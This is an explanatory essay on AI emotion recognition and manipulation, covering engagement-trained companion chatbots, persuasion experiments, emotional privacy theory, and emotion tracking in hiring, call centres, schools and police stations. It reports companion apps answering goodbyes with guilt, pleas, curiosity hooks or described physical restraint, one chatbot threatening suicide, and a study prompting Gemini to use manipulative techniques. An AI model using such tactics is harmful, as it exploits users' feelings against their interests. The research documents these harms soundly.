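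Companies train chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions in week-long randomised experiments, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest gain was 19.4%, on a measure of how much people engaged among those who used the characters.

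The main training signal came from paid annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also used real users' behaviour to choose some of the training examples. One model predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and another predicted a thumbs up. This training is less direct than the training in the simulation, because an annotator comparing two replies is probably not lonely and has no reason to reward a plea. But predicting whether a user will write again doesn't distinguish a user who is enjoying the conversation from one who feels unable to leave.

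The gains could have come from funnier replies, better images or emotional pressure. The main measures Nie and colleagues list for checking replies include length, emojis, positive tone, preachiness and needless refusals, but not guilt or pressure to stay. They found that training can go too far. One version won an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons when a model scored its replies, but real engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the team then set a limit on such scores. The limit was meant to protect engagement, so it would not stop manipulative replies that increased engagement.

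Some philosophers would say that a system can manipulate people only if somebody intends it to. Of the several alternatives described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk's seems to fit this case best. He holds that manipulation is influence by someone who doesn't care whether their method gives people good reasons. A company that rewards long conversations and never checks why they are long would meet that description. Research on "dark patterns", or interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense, ignores intent. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used such a definition in *Playing Games with My Heart* and found dark patterns in all five of the popular companion apps they examined. Intent still matters to how much blame the company deserves, and it can matter under laws that ban manipulative systems.

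### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could just close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones. To see how companion apps respond, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies to the 1,200 farewells.

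Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 43%, which does not match these rates.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments, though the abstract counts four. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit, and people could then leave or keep talking. In the last, 1,137 other people read one exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table covers the audit and these two experiments.

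| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
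| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The widely repeated claim that manipulation increases engagement by up to 14 times is based on responses to the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The claim is accurate for the number of messages, but people who received a neutral farewell hardly wrote anything more, so a single reply of "What is it?" was already over four times their average. The hint kept people in the conversation for about 80 seconds longer.

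The researchers' analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after the other replies, and it found no role for enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written more after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, people said again that they were leaving, and 43% contained a polite response. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

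Manipulation can also harm the company. After reading the plea or the description of physical restraint, people were more likely to say that they would leave the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable. But the hint, which kept people talking longest, did not significantly raise any of the measured risks. If real customers behave the same way, companies have a commercial reason to drop the riskier tactics and keep the most effective one. However, the ratings come from people imagining an app after one short exchange, so actual cancellations would be better evidence.

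The apps did not need to recognise an emotion to do any of this. Users who said goodbye were stating that they intended to leave, and the accounts in the audit had almost no history from which to infer a mood. The audit therefore shows that the apps use emotional pressure, but not that they aim it at people who are especially vulnerable to it.

The audit does not show why the replies occur either. Companies may have asked for them, or training for engagement may have favoured them. Some may be role-play, since several of the apps offer characters that users created, and a possessive lover in a story might well grab someone's arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time. That makes a commercial explanation plausible, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

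Interviews come closer to showing how replies can use a particular feeling. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. Its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. Another companion told a woman who feared dying alone that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". She said this made it seem more like a person than a tool. It later encouraged her to go out and talk to people, so its replies did not consistently isolate her.

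The worst case involved a chatbot character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. When a woman tried to end her relationship with it, the chatbot threatened to kill itself, which frightened her although she knew it wasn't a real person. Chen and Hiniker recruited volunteers online and contacted some people who had posted about their relationships, so their study cannot show how common such replies are. It does show how a reply can turn something the user has confided into a reason to stay, which the audit's four-message conversations could not show. Nobody has yet tested what repeated pleas do over months, and the 28-day ChatGPT trial, which measured dependence, did not include any.

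### Facebook's experiment and the leaked document

People worried about companies using people's feelings in this way before these chatbots existed, and two Facebook cases strongly influenced those worries. In one, Facebook tried to change users' emotions, and in the other it reportedly told advertisers that it could detect them.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Software then counted the positive and negative words in these users' own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

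The largest effect was a change of about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 of a standard deviation, which only a huge sample could have detected. Word counts are also a crude measure of feelings, since someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse. The public anger was mostly about consent. Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking users to take part, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this. The experiment is good evidence that a company can try to control people's moods without users noticing, though it does little to show that the attempt would work.

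In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by two Facebook executives in Australia. According to the report, the document told advertisers that Facebook could monitor posts and photos to work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless", and could identify "moments when young people need a confidence boost". An advertiser could use that information to reach a girl when she feels worthless and may be unusually receptive to an advert for make-up.

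Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, used anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target adverts. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review. The company's answer and the newspaper's account of the document can both be true, because Facebook could have described the ability to advertisers without selling it. No public evidence shows that an advertiser targeted a teenager by emotional state, or that such an advert would have worked better than an ordinary one.

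### Does personal information make persuasion work better?

Several experiments have tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. Giving a model personal information about the participant increased its influence on their opinion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect, and the most persuasive models were those whose replies contained the most factual claims.

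Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger advantage. They had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. For example, if 30% of people would have moved towards the human's position, about 44% would have moved towards GPT-4's. Without the details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

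The 81% compares a machine that has personal information with a person who doesn't, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI in a far larger sample, so their estimate is the better guide to what personal details add to a political argument, though it may not apply to other kinds of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues in which AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They suggest that the studies disagree partly because they define and apply personalisation differently.

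Manipulative language does not reliably help either. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence people's views on public policy or their choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. For one group, the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. For a second group, it had the same hidden goal but no such instruction. A third group read information cards instead.

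In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the other two subjects, the openly manipulative instructions worked better on some measures. For supplements, these instructions made people more likely to switch their preference, while the model without them was less effective than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. More emotional pressure therefore may not give a company more influence, so regulators cannot judge a system's influence by counting its appeals to guilt.

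None of these experiments used people's current emotional states. Unlike age or education, loneliness may change within a day, so knowing about it could help a company choose when to send a message, even if it doesn't improve the message's argument. Mood may also affect whether someone stays in a chat or buys something on impulse more than it affects their view on tax policy. The small effect in political persuasion is therefore only weak evidence about how well the targeting in the example of the lonely users would work.

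A randomised experiment could directly test whether knowing users' feelings makes them easier to manipulate. Adults would agree in advance to use a companion app for a month, knowing that some of its messages might try to influence them. All would receive the same number of mildly persuasive messages, such as invitations to stay a little longer. One group would receive them when the system inferred that they were lonely, another just after they reported feeling lonely, and a third at random times. The researchers would measure how long people stayed, then explain what the system had done and ask whether they minded.

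If all three groups responded alike, knowing that someone is lonely would make little difference, at least for messages like these. If the messages worked better at moments when a system inferred loneliness than at random ones, current systems could already exploit the feeling. If they worked better only when people had reported feeling lonely, users would be protected mainly by the system's mistakes, and that protection would weaken as emotion recognition improved.

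## What privacy does a person lose when their feelings are inferred?

Many people would object to a company inferring that they are lonely or grieving, even if it never used the inference to manipulate them. Suppose a woman whose husband died in the spring asks a chatbot how to make his lamb stew for one person. She doesn't mention his death, but the chatbot correctly infers that she is grieving. It might only reply more gently. It might also save a note that she is recently bereaved, which the company might use to choose the adverts she sees. The company drew only on words she typed herself, so it is not obvious what she has lost.

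### Telling a feeling and having it inferred

When people tell someone how they feel, they choose the listener, the moment and the words, and they can say no more than "I've been better". They lose those choices when a machine infers their feelings. A widow may talk about her grief with her sister every day and still want only a recipe from a chatbot.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a chatbot remembers (facts the user stated) and what it infers. If an employee asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a language model can guess at her job, her health and her relationship with her manager. The researchers built a tool that drew such inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences, which covered interests and goals as well as feelings.

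Most of the inferences didn't bother people, and comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one, and surprise made a large difference. Comfort averaged 3.2 for inferences that people found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.7 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. One woman saw that the tool thought she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it. She just hadn't expected her earlier chats to give it away. (People who volunteer their chat histories for research are probably less worried about privacy than most.)

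Such surprises make consent difficult. The widow knows what her message contains, but what a model can infer from it depends on what the model has learned from millions of other people and what else the company has stored about her. A better model may later infer more from the same saved message. Most people don't know that emotion recognition exists (Georgia Tech, 2025), so they can't weigh what a message might reveal.

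A person who knows that a chatbot infers her feelings can only partly prevent it. She could leave her husband out of her request, but she would have to guess which words revealed her feelings, and sending a message at three in the morning might suggest the same feelings. If she spoke to the chatbot, she would also have to control her voice.

Prégent argues in the thesis *Emotional privacy* that consent suits a particular disclosure on one occasion, but continuous emotion recognition affects everything a person does in front of it. Prégent imagines Marie, a surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, whose hospital monitors staff emotions to check that they are fit to operate. Marie may have agreed to this as a surgeon, but the monitor cannot separate her feelings about work from her feelings about her children, so in practice she has agreed to it as a mother too. Prégent accepts consent for brief,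 narrow uses, such as an airport checkpoint where travellers agree to emotional analysis in return for faster screening, but concedes that the need to travel puts some pressure on them.

### What the main accounts of privacy condemn

The oldest of the modern accounts treats privacy as control. Alan Westin, whose 1967 book Prégent discusses, defined it as people's ability to decide when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. The widow never decided to share her grief, so on this view the inference itself reduces her privacy, even if the chatbot uses it only to comfort her.

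This account has a gap, because the widow can still decide whom to tell even though the chatbot has found out another way. The philosophers Jakob Mainz and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt therefore define control as the ability to stop someone who tries to get the information, which the widow lacked. Prégent objects that this definition risks turning ordinary perceptiveness into a violation. For example, the widow also couldn't stop her butcher from noticing her black coat and small order.

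Kevin Macnish avoids that problem for software by arguing that people lose privacy only when a person who understands the information actually gets it. By this standard, the widow loses no privacy until an employee reads her chat, even if software has been using her grief to choose her adverts for months. The standard seems too lenient, since software can now act on a feeling without any human learning of it.

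Under Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, information should move in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient can properly tell a doctor about a drinking problem, but the doctor can't properly tell a car insurer. If a new practice changes any of these elements, Nissenbaum presumes a violation, then checks whether it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one.

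The gentler reply probably passes, because it helps the widow in the conversation she chose to have. The advert probably fails, because it uses her grief for something unrelated to cooking. The saved note is harder to judge, because people use chatbots both as cookbooks, which would not remember her bereavement, and as friends, who would. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study, who mainly used ChatGPT for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Prégent, like other critics, also finds the account conservative. If adverts chosen by mood became normal, people would come to expect them, and the account would provide weaker grounds for objecting to them.

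Prégent defines emotional privacy as the ability to manage how easily others can read our emotions. This is not a right to be unreadable, since people blush and their friends notice. A violation occurs when something makes a person's efforts to show or hide a feeling completely useless. One correct guess about the widow is an ordinary loss, much like the butcher's, but it would be a violation if no choice of words could keep her grief hidden. The saved note is a step in that direction, because it brings her grief into later conversations where she might have hidden it.

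Prégent considers imaginary systems that are never wrong, and writes mainly about faces, voices and bodies. The account is therefore more useful as a warning about where the technology could lead than as a judgement on current chatbots.

All these accounts must answer the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who asked what makes a street camera worse than a neighbour watching from a window. Prégent replies that people read each other as part of an exchange, in which the observer can be wrong, reconsider or politely pretend not to notice, while a perfect machine would read everyone constantly and give them no say. His reply fits a hospital monitor better than a chatbot, which the widow can correct in her next message. Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold had answered Ryberg by pointing to the power of the institution behind the camera, and Goold also to its capacity to keep records. Their reply suits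 chatbots better, because the company running one, unlike the butcher, can keep a file on the bereavements of a million customers.

### When the inference is wrong

Now suppose the husband is alive and working on an oil rig until March. The woman is enjoying the quiet, but the chatbot still infers that she is grieving.

One can argue that this does not harm her privacy, because privacy protects facts about a person and the company has learned none. If it treats her badly because of its mistake, it has wronged her by misrepresenting her, as a newspaper does when it invents an affair. On this argument, she needs a more accurate system.

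Alexis Shore Ingber, who co-wrote a survey described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), takes the opposite view. Ingber argues that people's discomfort with emotion recognition shows it raises serious privacy concerns even when it is inaccurate. Discomfort alone doesn't prove this, because people also dislike being misdescribed. A better reason is that correcting a wrong inference can require a person to reveal something private. To stop the chatbot's condolences, the woman has to explain where her husband is. If he were in prison instead of on an oil rig, she might prefer to let the condolences continue.

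Other people may also believe the label. In Prégent's story, Marie's colleagues see a screen that describes her as "Not emotionally ready to proceed." Prégent points out that they do not learn her actual emotional state, but the message still ruins her effort to appear composed. It would do so just as thoroughly if it were wrong.

The case that a wrong guess about a person's feelings harms her privacy is strong when somebody acts on the guess or she has to correct it. She loses very little if the software deletes the guess without using it.

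Making a system more accurate reduces the number of people it misdescribes but can increase the number it exposes. Suppose a system labels 100 users as bereaved and is right about 60. It exposes 60 people and misdescribes 40. If an improved version is right about 90, it misdescribes only 10 but exposes 90. Monteiro and colleagues found that participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered wrong and 15 they considered accurate. In one of the wrong ones, the tool took a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted into ChatGPT and treated it as a fact about the participant.

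### What people accept

Picard was among the first to study how emotion sensing affects privacy. Reynolds and Picard (2004), in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, proposed that designers should tell users which emotions a system detects, who sees the results and what the results are for, so that users can accept or refuse the terms. In an online questionnaire, people imagined a music or news website that detected feelings such as joy or anger through a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse. About half of them also read a contract that limited the use of the data to recommendations and promised anonymity.

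People who saw the contract gave an average rating of 3.4 on a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), while the others gave 2.6. The contract helped, but the average stayed on the "invaded" side of the scale. It made no significant difference to whether people would use the system. Only 64 people completed the questionnaire, each rating four scenarios. The reported statistics match an analysis that treats the 256 ratings as if they came from 256 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The contract was also unusually good, because participants read that they had used the system for a month and found that it kept every promise.

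Later surveys have found similar unease. In the Michigan survey of nearly 600 Americans, comfort with emotion recognition was low in all 11 settings, even health care, where it was highest. People minded somewhat less if the system detected happiness or surprise. *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025) found that workers and patients preferred systems that use speech or text to those that use faces, but judged all the systems unfavourably.

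Surveys about chatbots have produced conflicting results on whether it matters who gets the information. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users scenarios in which someone shared chatbot conversations. The researchers varied the recipient, the purpose and five other details, and collected 9,000 judgements. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details all made sharing more acceptable. The researchers found no detectable effect from whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

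Monteiro and colleagues' participants did care who received an inference. They rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 with the chatbot company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside services acting on it for the user.

The two results may be compatible. Every scenario in Tran and colleagues' survey involved passing on conversations, while Monteiro and colleagues compared the company people had chosen to talk to with outsiders. People may object mainly to information leaving that company, and care less about which outsider receives it. If so, Nissenbaum is right that the recipient matters, but people distinguish between recipients less finely than her account suggests.

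Acceptance in a survey is also a poor guide to what people would choose freely. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study said they had "signed away that violation" in exchange for help with emails, which sounds more like resignation than approval.

### What companies do with chats

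AI companies' policies on using people's conversations changed considerably in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train models on their conversations. If they agreed, it said, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. OpenAI already trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless users opted out.

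Meta announced in October 2025 that it would soon use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on its other services. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target adverts. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, chosen to suit the conversation, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not see conversations, that users could turn personalisation off, and that adverts would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of adverts.

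These promises keep adverts away from certain topics, but they do not cover moods. The widow is talking about stew, so a system could keep adverts away from her grief only by first inferring that she is grieving.

Advertisers can also infer some of what is in conversations they never see. Suppose a company sells cruises for single people and its advert appears only to users who seem recently bereaved. If the company knows how the advert was targeted, it can guess that anyone who clicks has recently lost someone. OpenAI's exclusions may well prevent this particular advert, but advertisers could learn in the same way about any feeling that an AI company does not count as sensitive, such as boredom or impatience. Data-protection law limits some of these uses, more strictly in Europe than in most of the United States.

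### Remedies and their limits

Processing recordings on the user's own device keeps them away from the company, which removes a large risk. But the device can still build a profile of the user and act on it. Prégent cites Kopernica, a product whose maker advertises that it reads emotions "at the edge", meaning on or near the device. The product also profiles each user's typical patterns and likely reactions. A device can also reveal its owner's feelings to other people in the room. Prégent imagines Alfred, whose watch and glasses monitor his stress. At a dinner with friends, his phone lights up with "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two guests see it. Prégent's solution is a chart that Alfred has to open deliberately, which would protect his privacy here more than any change in where the data is processed.

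Deleting data quickly limits how much a company can piece together about someone over time, but it doesn't prevent an advert from appearing seconds after a message. A note such as "recently bereaved" may also remain after the chat it came from is gone, unless the company deletes both. A court can also stop a company from deleting data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, and the order applied for several months.

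Removing names and other identifying details protects people when a company shares chats, but it does little inside the conversation, because a phrase like "stew for one" contains no name to remove. Monteiro and colleagues make a similar point about differential privacy, which adds random noise so that statistics or a trained model reveal very little about any one person. It can help hide whether the widow's chat was in the training data, but it doesn't stop the finished model from inferring that she is grieving.

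Companies could also show people what they have inferred and let them correct it, as Picard's idea of symmetry would require. Monteiro and colleagues' tool links each inference to the messages behind it, and several participants enjoyed this. One compared it to a journal. Another wanted to be able to reply "you're wrong", because the tool had inferred a habit from a single request. But one participant, who had cared for someone while studying intensively, was upset to see those struggles summarised on a screen.

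Correction also works better for facts than for feelings. The woman whose husband is on an oil rig can delete "widowed" with confidence, but she may be less sure about "anxious" because, as Picard points out, people often cannot name their own feelings. The correction button achieves little if the company believes its label over her denial.

An off switch is the simplest remedy. It works for a camera, a saved profile or personalised adverts, but it cannot stop a chatbot inferring a person's feelings from what they write.

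### Can a chatbot avoid noticing?

A developer might object that these demands are impossible to meet, because a language model has to use the emotional content of a message to predict a suitable reply. Claude's internal activity changes when a user mentions a death, and an instruction not to mention grief would change the reply without removing that information. On this view, rules can sensibly govern only what companies store and how they use it.

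This is largely right about the words a user chooses to type, but it doesn't excuse everything else. A company makes a separate decision when it adds a classifier that turns the model's passing response into a label in a database, or when it analyses tone of voice, which Google made an optional setting. Prégent suggests asking whether a service needs to make emotions legible at all before asking how to protect the results. A recipe service, for example, may not need to.

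Rules about collection are also easier to check than rules about use. An outsider can find out whether an app uses the camera, but cannot easily find out whether a company's advertising system uses a mood score. Rules about use would therefore need inspections or a strong legal duty behind them. *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) proposes one such duty, loyalty, which generally means not using what people have entrusted to you against their interests. Under this duty, a company could soften its reply to the widow but not sell to her while she is vulnerable.

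### Leaving people unread, and noticing danger

Detecting which users are in danger conflicts with keeping conversations private. Only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning, but software has to check everyone's conversations to find them. If users can turn this checking off, some of those who most need help will do so, since a person planning suicide may not want anyone to interfere. If they can't, nobody can use the service without having their conversations checked.

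Prégent holds that other interests can sometimes outweigh emotional privacy. The thesis gives the example of dementia care, where a system might detect distress in residents who can no longer say that they are frightened or in pain. The case for detection is at least as strong when a user is at risk of suicide. But this only justifies checking for danger, and doesn't justify a company using the results for adverts or a general profile. The company could keep the detector separate from its advertising and profiling, and discard the result whenever the detector finds no danger.

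The chatbot could also ask the widow how she is doing. "How have you been since he died?" would be presumptuous after a question about stew, but "Are you cooking for yourself these days?" lets her say as much as she likes. If she answers, she has told the chatbot something herself rather than having it inferred. Asking is less reliable with someone who is determined to hide a plan.

A company that deletes everything after each conversation will miss warning signs spread over several conversations. ChatGPT's safety summaries are meant to catch these signs, but keeping such notes leaves a company holding some of the most sensitive information it could have about a person. Users who know about the notes may also decide not to mention suicide.

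## Who is harmed when employers, schools and police use emotion recognition?

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's guesses about her mood can stop using it, but people have less choice when employers, schools or police use emotion recognition. A job applicant who refuses a video interview usually gives up the chance of the job, and a pupil in a classroom or a suspect in a police station cannot leave. People may not know that software is analysing them, because employers and schools can run it on call recordings or security footage they already collect.

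Whoever chooses the system also loses little from its mistakes. Suppose 200 people apply for five jobs, and 40 of them would do the work well. If the software wrongly rejects 20 of those 40, the employer can still fill every post with a good candidate, while 20 people have lost their chance. The employer will probably never notice, because it doesn't see how the people it rejected would have performed.

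### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, records job candidates answering set questions and sells software that scores the recordings. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's tools, which supposedly measured qualities such as "emotional intelligence", were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. According to EPIC, more than 700 employers used HireVue, and the company claimed to collect data from interviews that included candidates' "intonation" and "emotions".

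*HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. In *Industry leadership*, the company's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), explained that faces added little once the software had analysed candidates' words. She told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said this contribution wasn't worth the concern about bias.

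HireVue's models predicted job performance, so these figures don't show how well the software recognised emotions. They are more useful to an employer than emotion recognition scores would be, and they suggest that candidates put up with facial analysis for almost no benefit to anyone.

HireVue now scores only the transcript of what a candidate says, not their face or tone of voice, according to its *Better hiring science means better hiring results*. Scoring transcripts can also be unfair. An audit HireVue commissioned was mostly favourable, but it found that minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the software struggled to score. It also recommended checking for bias against accents.

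The disputes have continued in court. HR Dive describes a man who applied to the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and later learned that HireVue had analysed his interview with software from Affectiva, the company Picard co-founded. He alleged that he could neither opt out nor challenge the result, and that the interview amounted to an illegal lie detector test. The judge let the case proceed, but the parties settled before any court decided whether he was right. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) covers a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union against the software company Intuit, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion. The complaint alleges, among other things, that HireVue's platform disadvantaged people by race. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations.

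### Call centres and offices

Call centres have monitored staff for decades, and software now lets them score every call. In a survey of British telecoms and finance call centres, 81.3% of respondents said their employer recorded them constantly, typically with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative speech is. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40% (Pannini and Benassi, 2026, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*). Workers described scores that dropped without explanation and feared penalties for their tone or accent. They felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

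Some systems also prompt people as they work. Tech Brew reports that software at the insurer MetLife monitors call-centre agents' energy, pace and tone, and shows a picture of a coffee cup to anyone who sounds tired.

Burger King is testing headsets that track how friendly its staff are to customers (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). The headsets detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and the company calls them a coaching tool. The company is also working on detecting tone, according to Engadget's *Burger King will use AI to monitor employee 'friendliness'* (2026). That would be a considerable change for the staff, because a worker who can prove that she said "thank you" has no way to prove that she sounded warm.

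Cameras can do the same in an office. *WELD* (2025) presents a dataset of employees' facial expressions, which researchers collected over several years through one organisation's existing security cameras. According to the paper, a drawback of wearable sensors is that people must cooperate by charging and wearing them. That requirement also lets employees refuse, because they can choose not to wear the device.

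### Classrooms

EPIC (2024) gave examples from schools in comments to the Dutch data protection authority. Cameras in some Chinese classrooms reportedly photographed pupils' faces every second. The system labelled pupils "focused" if they looked at the board and "distracted" if they rummaged in their desks. One Chinese firm combined emotion recognition with grades and classed pupils who listened attentively but did badly as "falsely earnest". A teacher might wonder whether such a pupil had trouble reading, but the label implies that the pupil was only pretending to pay attention. In September 2019 China's education ministry said it would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools.

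American schools have bought microphones that are supposed to detect aggression before a fight starts. The news organisation ProPublica examined one such detector in 2019, and EPIC summarises the results. The detector's makers had trained it on sound from a Dutch pub district, and in schools it reacted to cheering, loud laughter and coughing. Each false alarm may send a security guard to confront a pupil who has done nothing wrong.

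EPIC also cites a survey in which 58% of students said monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts. The survey covered school surveillance in general, so it doesn't show how much emotion recognition adds to this effect, but pupils who hide their confusion from a camera also hide it from their teacher.

### Police stations and borders

In May 2021 the BBC reported that an unnamed software engineer said he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. He said the police tested the system on Uyghurs strapped into restraint chairs, and that it produced a pie chart with a red segment for negative or anxious feelings. The evidence comes mainly from him, and outsiders could not examine the system. Even if the system worked perfectly, its results would not be evidence of guilt,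 because almost anyone in that chair would be anxious.

The European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ended in 2019. A virtual border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software looked for small facial movements that supposedly indicated lying. Its developers reported an accuracy of about 75% in an early test with 32 people. At that rate, if one traveller in 1,000 is lying, the system would wrongly flag about 250 of the other 999. When a reporter for *The Intercept* tried it at the Hungarian border, it rated four of her 16 truthful answers as false. The system never went into regular use.

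American airports had tried something similar with human observers. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. It also concluded that people's ability to detect lies from behaviour is about the same as chance or slightly better. Software trained on the same behavioural signs may be faster and more consistent, but it relies on the same evidence.

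### The work of looking happy

Some jobs require workers to produce or hide feelings, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. Sociologists call this "emotional labour", and emotion recognition lets employers enforce it all day.

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employers used emotion recognition. A customer service representative said that when the software rated her as not perky enough, she got a message saying, "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She said the monitoring "drains the snot out of" her.

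One teacher disagreed with some of the lesson plans she had to teach. Software analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, so she controlled her expression and lowered her voice to hide her disagreement from her employer. The employer used the software's results to coach teachers on how they should feel about the plans, and warned that those who expressed themselves wrongly might lose their jobs.

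Only one of the six said his employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that monitored staff by webcam, and he said everyone had to sign the form to keep their job. Reynolds and Picard's ethical contract between designers and users assumes that people are free to refuse.

A healthcare aide described the most serious case. Her colleague was pregnant, had not told their employer, and was often in a low mood. When the employer raised her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, the colleague felt forced to explain. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. This is a second-hand account of one workplace, but it shows how much harm a system can do when it reads someone's mood correctly, as it did here by the aide's account.

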